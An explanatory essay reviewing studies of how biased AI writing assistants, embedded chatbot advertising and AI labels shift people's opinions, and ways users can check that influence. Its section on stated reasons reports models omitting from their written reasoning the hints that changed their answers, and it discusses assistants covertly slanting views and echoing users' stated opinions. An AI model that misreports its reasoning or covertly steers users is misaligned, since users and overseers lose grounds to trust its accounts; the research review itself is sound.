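A later study collected some opinions in advance to avoid relying on such memories. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The first was about standardised testing in education and had 1,485 participants, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Some participants wrote without help, others received suggestions of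 about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third group read a fixed list of the AI system's arguments before writing alone.

On a five-point scale, opinions in the autocomplete group were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those in the control group, or almost an eighth of the scale's range. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments can account for only part of the shift. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may differ from the control group in other ways. But if they rejected them because they opposed testing, the comparison would understate the shift.

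The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who had rated their opinions weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Unlike the control group, participants with the assistant moved towards its position.

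The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. According to Science News, about three-quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Accounts of the warning differ. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would give people no reason to look for bias. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people the AI system was going to be biased, or had been.

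The experiment is good evidence that such a warning does not remove the influence, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. If the control, assistant, warning and explanation groups were equal in size, each had about 274 people. By the formula given earlier, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, that would be about a quarter of a point, or half the shift in the first experiment. Using people's earlier ratings would improve the chance of detecting a difference, but the experiment could still easily have missed the effect of a warning that removed a tenth of the influence.

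Researchers who mislead participants usually rely on a debriefing to repair the damage. This raises an ethical problem, because a participant can understand the deception and still keep the opinion it produced.

### Judging suggestions instead of producing ideas

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found the assistant's arguments easier to recall afterwards.

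Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for an explanation in the writing process. They had 19 people write with a slanted assistant, then immediately replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. People normally begin by searching their memories for something to say. In the study, a suggestion appeared after a second or two, before many of them had finished searching, and they stopped to read it. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing", one said. "I'm reading the sentence."

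Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than composing a sentence. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Afterwards, writers adapted the text to their own experience. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing" because the writer mainly responds to ideas the system produced.

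They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded, sorting the text into 20 topics, such as mental health. Writers were much more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had suggested something about it, even after the researchers accounted for the text that writers accepted directly. Part of that association could come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun.

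This account would explain why the warnings failed. A warned writer checks each suggestion more carefully for claims that are false or that she disagrees with. But the resident could agree with every sentence about road safety and still never think of the shopkeepers who need deliveries. The suggestions slant which ideas she considers, and she can't detect that by checking sentences one at a time. She also feels in control because she can delete anything. Even an interviewee who noticed how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them still accepted a few.

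The interviews support this explanation but don't prove it, because people can't always say why they wrote something, even while watching a replay. A stronger test would be to delay the suggestions until writers have listed their own ideas, then check whether their opinions shift less.

### Writers who knew and still chose the AI text

Some people may notice a change and accept it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the United Kingdom. In the main study, each writer rated three political proposals, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own text. Writers edited the AI version until it reflected their opinion, then chose between it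 and their own paragraph.

The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of these cases, they said the AI version expressed their opinion better. But to readers who didn't know which version they had received, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales from 0 to 100. The writers also seemed clearer, better informed, more educated and richer.

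Writers welcomed some of these changes and disliked others. Their average comfort with AI making their writing clearer was 80.8 out of 100, compared with 35.0 for AI making their politics seem more extreme.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing and again before choosing. Depending on their group, they read that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the notices detectably changed how often people edited the AI text or how often they preferred it.

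Röttger and colleagues think writers were making a trade-off, and another of their experiments supports this. They generated several AI paragraphs for each writer and used models trained on readers' ratings to select the one closest in extremity to the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but it also made the writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI text did, and the share who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so writers may find it hard to get one without the other. Instructing the AI models to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration.

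That explains why a writer who knows about the exaggeration might accept it, but these writers may not have known, even after seeing a notice. A writer told what AI "tends" to do can still think her own paragraph is an exception. Only about 160 people saw each version, and with three choices per person, the study would probably have missed a change in preference of less than about 9 percentage points. The conclusion that notices to users "cannot curb" unwelcome distortions is therefore too strong. A fairer test would show each writer how readers had judged her two paragraphs and then ask her to choose.

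Park Hanwoo, a professor of media and communication at Yeungnam University, says in Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* that developers need to address the problem during design. The results support his view, but a developer who reduced the exaggeration might lose customers to one who hadn't.

A writer's acceptance also doesn't protect her readers, and neither does a notice on her screen. In a further experiment, nearly 8,000 people read paragraphs without knowing that AI had helped with some of them. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on average than the human ones. The difference was 2.87 points for the paragraphs AI had changed most, and was not significant for those it had changed least.

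### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

Users need to know when someone has paid for part of an answer. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a relevant product and worked it into the reply. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a calorie-tracking app. The researchers asked 179 people to complete everyday tasks using a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Participants did not know that the study was about advertising.

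The label appeared at the bottom right of the chatbot's page. Of the people who had it, 49.15% noticed no advertisements. That matches 29 of 59 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 62%. Very few people clicked on the label, and several asked the chatbot about the advertisements instead. Tang and colleagues add that people often noticed the product but didn't think of it as an advertisement, so some who missed the advertising had seen the recommendation and taken it for ordinary advice.

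People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the ordinary chatbot's replies, although the advertisements slightly reduced the chatbot's scores on standard tests. But participants who saw labelled advertisements found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once people learned what the chatbot was doing, many called the practice manipulative.

The label therefore affected people's opinion of the chatbot. Its effect on what they would buy is less clear. In an article republished by Inside Retail, two of the researchers write that many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to it. These self-reports can't replace a record of what each group bought.

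According to the article, OpenAI is introducing advertisements in ChatGPT and has said that the ads will not alter the chatbot's replies. That would make labelling much easier, because a company can put a label on a separate box. A sponsored recommendation in the middle of a fitness plan is harder to label because it affects the advice around it, and the user can't tell what the plan would have contained without the sponsorship.

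### Labels that identify AI as the author

Labels that disclose only that AI wrote a text are simpler still. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies:

- research into geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate;
- drug imports;
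- pay for college athletes;
- making social media platforms liable for content.

The researchers chose topics on which few people hold firm views. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another was told that a human policy expert wrote it, and the third saw no label.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a change over time rather than a comparison with people who read nothing, because every group read a persuasive message. The comparison between labels is sound because the text was identical. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the shift by as much as a fifth. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message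 was or whether they intended to share it.

People noticed this label, and about 95% of those who saw it believed that AI had written the message. Only about half of Tang and colleagues' participants noticed the labelled advertisements, but a label presented with a single message is much harder to miss than one in the corner of a busy page. This label also described the model as an "expert", which may have offset any distrust, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have a different effect.

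An AI label may reduce influence slightly compared with a human expert label. Opinions moved 1.04 points less with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. Among older participants the gap was 3.13 points and statistically significant, but the researchers tested several characteristics, and this result only narrowly passed their correction for multiple tests. This is the closest any experiment in this section came to showing that disclosure reduces influence on opinions.

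Some earlier studies appeared to find a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI than when they were labeled as written by a human. But people may call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it. In another study from the survey, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

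### Timing, detail and the kind of influence

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant was biased | Before writing, or just after | Opinion | No reduction detected |
| Röttger and colleagues | AI tends to change how writers come across | Before editing, and again before choosing | Editing and choice of text | No change detected |
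| Tang and colleagues | The replies contained advertisements | During the conversation | Noticing, and trust in the chatbot | About half noticed, and trust fell |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI model wrote the message | With the message | Opinion | No reduction detected |

Timing alone doesn't explain the failures, since people received information before, during and after exposure. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear next to the biased suggestions. None of these experiments tested that placement.

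The lack of detail may matter more, because a person who learns that an assistant is biased still has to work out which of her thoughts to discount, and by how much. Warnings can restore some recall after misinformation because a witness can go back to her own memory of the event, but the resident had no firm opinion to go back to. She would at least know what to look for if a notice said that the assistant had offered her eleven sentences for the closure and one against.

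Whether a label should reduce an AI system's influence also depends on the kind of influence. A reader has no reason to discard an accurate accident figure on learning that an AI system supplied it. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages by hand, and they suggest that evidence-based arguments may be persuasive whoever writes them. A label that doesn't reduce such rational persuasion has not necessarily failed. But an advertising label shows that someone paid for the recommendation, which is a good reason to trust it less. That may be why trust fell in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but the studies measured different things, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Researchers could test it directly by showing people the same slanted answer with different labels, such as "AI-generated", the sponsor's name or a list of the arguments left out, and then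 measuring their opinions and purchases.

### What a label can still do

In most of these experiments, people who saw a warning or label had to carry on. Outside the laboratory, the resident could read that an assistant favours the closure and decide to write her letter without it. Because the experiments don't measure how many people would stop using the assistant, they may underestimate how much a warning protects the public as a whole. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study could use their own paragraph instead, but mostly chose the AI version. Even then, a notice lets a writer give informed consent, because she knows that a clearer letter may make her seem more extreme when she chooses to send it.

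Labels can also help people choose between products. If users trust a chatbot less once they know its advice contains advertisements, a rival without advertisements could attract them. A company that sells advertisements therefore has a reason to make its labels easy to miss. A regulator could judge a label by whether people notice it, for example by asking a sample of users afterwards whether an answer was sponsored and requiring most of them to get it right.

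Finally, labels help outsiders audit AI systems. Researchers can use the machine-readable marks that EU law requires to estimate how much of what people read comes from AI systems, at least where the marks survive copying and editing. An auditor who knows which answers are sponsored can compare them with unsponsored answers to the same questions. If she finds a paid recommendation without a label, she can report the missing label without proving that the recommendation changed anyone's mind.

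## How can a person check the effect on their own judgement?

People are poor judges of how much an AI system has influenced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were more happy or more sad on average. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The biased system called about 65% of the sets "more sad" when only half were. Participants changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed.

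A less obvious effect appeared in the answers people gave on each trial before they saw the system's answer. They called 49.9% of the sets "more sad" before they began working with the system, 50.7% in their first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. They had learned the system's bias and were applying it themselves. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the learned bias lasted beyond the session.

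In a separate experiment on people's beliefs about influence, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Each person worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and a biased one that overestimated the share by about 25 points on average. Afterwards, people said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. "Equally" is approximate, because the researchers were comparing a gain in accuracy with a gain in bias, which have no natural common unit. But Jakesch and colleagues found a similar pattern among users of writing assistants, so people may notice influence mainly when they welcome it.

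### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

The simplest check is to write down a judgement before asking for advice. The same note can protect recall, and it gives a starting point from which to measure a change. Suppose the resident guesses that closing her street would add 40 seconds to the average car journey. A chatbot estimates 70 seconds, and she settles on 55. Researchers call the share of the distance she moved the weight of advice:

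weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5

A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. In the Bayesian rule given earlier, where *p* is the weight of her own opinion and *q* is the weight she gives the testimony, the weight of advice equals *q* / (*p* + *q*). She can therefore estimate how heavily she relied on the chatbot without introspecting.

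A high value is no fault if the advice is good. If the true delay is 60 seconds, moving from 40 to 55 cuts her error from 20 seconds to 5. If it is 35, the same move raises her error from 5 seconds to 20. How far she ought to move depends on who is usually more accurate. If her errors and the chatbot's are unrelated, and neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the best weight is:

(her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (the chatbot's typical error)²]

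If her typical error is twice the chatbot's, this comes to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so a weight of 0.5 would be too low. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites earlier researchers who criticised the measure because it does not capture whether people can tell good advice from bad. For questions whose answers she can look up later, the resident could instead count how often she accepted right advice, which should be high, and how often she accepted wrong advice, which should be low.

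The formula also fails when the advice equals her first estimate, because it then divides by zero. When the two are close, it gives unreliable results. If the chatbot had said 41 and she had ended at 43, her weight of advice would be 3. Advice that agrees with someone can still affect them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people working alone changed their answers on about 4% of trials, compared with 0.3% for people whose AI partner agreed with them. Agreement seems to have discouraged people from reconsidering. Recording her confidence before and after the advice would help the resident notice such an effect.

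To look for a bias she has already learned from an AI system, a person would need judgements she made before she started using it, or judgements from someone similar who has never used it. Noting her own judgement just before she sees the system's advice cannot reveal this bias, because the bias would already affect what she writes.

### When explanations help people reject wrong advice

Chatbots usually give reasons for their advice, and users might hope to recognise bad advice by its bad reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 recruits on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that blindly following it would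 not make people more accurate.

People who saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without help. People who also saw an explanation of the answer got 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

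In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people check an explanation when checking is much less work than solving the problem. Their participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some groups saw the AI's route on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the chosen exit. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no detectable difference. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help at any size.

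Making mistakes more obvious helped further. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted no wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

A route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can follow it and see whether it works. No similar check can prove that a council should close a street, but the resident can still check the facts in an answer. This is quick if the answer links to the right row of the council's accident table, whereas checking three paragraphs about road safety may take as long as researching the subject herself.

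### Making people think first

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, which it calls cognitive forcing functions. Users had to click to see the AI's advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

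When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice and explanation found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the think-first designs found it 27% of the time, and people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Thinking first recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. It also reduced the share who accepted the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

People rated the think-first designs as more complex, though their average trust in the AI and their wish to keep using the system did not fall significantly. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with thinking first and 56% without, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% on the full task of finding both the ingredient and its best substitute. Others went from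 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Some designs may avoid the extra effort. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. A design called "Assumptions" reduced overreliance the most without adding to their mental load.

A user can adopt two of Buçinca and colleagues' designs by writing her answer before she opens the chatbot or by opening it only when she gets stuck. People may not keep this up without an experimenter.

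### Explanations from language models

Language models write fluent explanations for almost any answer, including wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, 78.2% of responses agreed with it if it came alone, 82.8% if it came with only an explanation, 68.2% if it came with only links to sources, and 76.9% if it came with both.

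The links would probably have helped more if people had opened them more often. Participants opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Participants also agreed with wrong explanations less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%, compared with 83.3% for consistent ones). One, for example, claimed that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population and then gave figures showing about half. A user can look for contradictions without expert knowledge, but not every wrong explanation contains one.

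*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on LSAT questions. People overcame 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they had an explanation from a language model, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. They also accepted more of its correct answers. One possible reason is that people can check a logical argument using only what is in the question, whereas they may have to look up a fact such as Brazil's population. This cannot fully explain the result, because Bansal and colleagues found that explanations written by people made participants do worse on the same kind of question when the AI was wrong.

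Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. The table shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that participants accepted.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
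| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers with the model's full reasoning as without it, so the figures don't support their conclusion that showing the reasoning increases misplaced trust. Showing arguments for and against an answer looks better, but each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each. With about 100 judgements per group, a 7-point difference could easily be chance. Asking a chatbot for the case against its own answer takes little effort, so it is worth trying while researchers run a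 larger test.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Kim and colleagues point out that chatbots usually give evidence that an answer is right, which may not reflect how the model reached it. Users may not notice the difference. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a second model wrote one-sided arguments after the first had answered. Participants still said in 83% of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the first model's actual reasoning.

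That reasoning isn't a reliable record either. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may behave differently, but a user has no easy way to tell. If the resident suspects that her old letter is affecting the chatbot's advice, she would do better to remove the letter and ask her original question again than to ask the chatbot whether the letter matters.

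### Comparing answers

Many chatbots let users turn stored memory off or start a temporary conversation without it. Suppose the resident asks, "Should the council close my street to through traffic? Begin with yes or no." The chatbot answers yes with memory on and no with memory off. She might conclude that her stored letter made the difference.

One pair of answers is very weak evidence, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models changed their answer when users repeated the same question. If this chatbot says yes 60% of the time and no otherwise, whatever the setting, two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

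A person testing whether an assistant's memory affects its answers should ask the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off, using the same words and a new conversation each time. They should alternate between the two settings in case the company updates the product partway through, and decide in advance how many times to ask so that they aren't tempted to stop when the results look interesting. Suppose they get 9 yeses out of 10 with memory on and 3 out of 10 with it off. If memory made no difference, the 12 yeses would be scattered at random among the 20 answers, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. They would learn almost nothing from a split of 7 and 5, because one at least that uneven would occur about 65% of the time.

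A real difference isn't necessarily a fault. If the chatbot remembers that she uses a wheelchair, it may have good reason to give her different advice. She should also compare the arguments, because a chatbot could say yes in both settings but mention the shopkeepers' deliveries only when memory is off.

To find out whether the chatbot just agrees with her, she could begin half of her requests with "I support the closure" and the other half with "I oppose the closure", and keep the rest identical. If it recommends closure in nine of ten requests that state support and in two of ten that state opposition, its recommendation depends mostly on the opinion she states. The question itself needs to be neutral, because any competent assistant would answer differently if asked for reasons to close the street than if asked for reasons to keep it open.

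She could also ask another company's chatbot. If the two disagree consistently, she knows the advice depends on the product she chose. Agreement is less informative, because companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share a slant.

These comparisons measure changes in the chatbot's answers, not in her judgement, and reading 20 answers about her street may itself influence her. Someone who makes the same kind of judgement repeatedly, such as scoring grant applications, could toss a coin for each one, look at the AI's score first if it lands heads, and score alone if it lands tails. After 100 applications, a gap between her average scores with and without the AI's would suggest that seeing its scores tends to raise or lower hers. Researchers make a similar comparison when they switch memory implants on and off between word lists. But if she learns the AI's bias,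 as participants did in the faces experiment, it will also affect the applications she scores alone, and the gap will be smaller than the AI's full effect.

### Tools that could do the checking

Few people will ask a chatbot the same question 20 times. Software could do much of this work.

| Tool | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources beside an answer | Deployed in many chatbots, and tested by Kim and colleagues | Most people in the test never opened one |
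| A prompt to answer before seeing advice | Tested by Buçinca and colleagues | People may reject good advice too |
| A record of which text a writer typed, pasted or generated | Deployed, for example in Grammarly's Authorship feature | Omits the influence of suggestions the writer read but didn't use |
| A log of every suggestion, used or not | Used by researchers, but only a proposal as a tool for writers | Someone has to judge which side each suggestion favours |
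| A button that repeats a question under other settings | Tested with 19 people, in the user-model dashboard; only a proposal for stored memory and framing | Many answers cost more than one |
| A notice to each user when the configuration changes | Only a proposal | Doesn't reveal the effect of the change |

A log for writers would have to include the suggestions they ignored. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that opinions shifted even among writers who accepted none of the assistant's words. For those writers, a record of accepted text would have shown no contribution from the assistant. The log should display every suggestion, grouped by topic and by the side it favoured, along with the topics the assistant never raised. The resident could read it before sending her letter and ask herself what was missing. The log would also reveal what she had considered writing and rejected, so it is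 safest kept on her own computer, where she can delete it.

A notice about configuration could be equally specific. Many companies publish release notes, but these describe changes to a product in general. A personal notice could say that the chatbot now draws on her past conversations, or that its default persona has become warmer, and give the date. Warnings in earlier experiments achieved little, so such a notice probably wouldn't protect her judgement by itself, but she would know from it when to repeat her comparisons. If she had saved her questions and the earlier answers, she could put the same questions to the new version and compare the answers, even after the company had withdrawn the old one.
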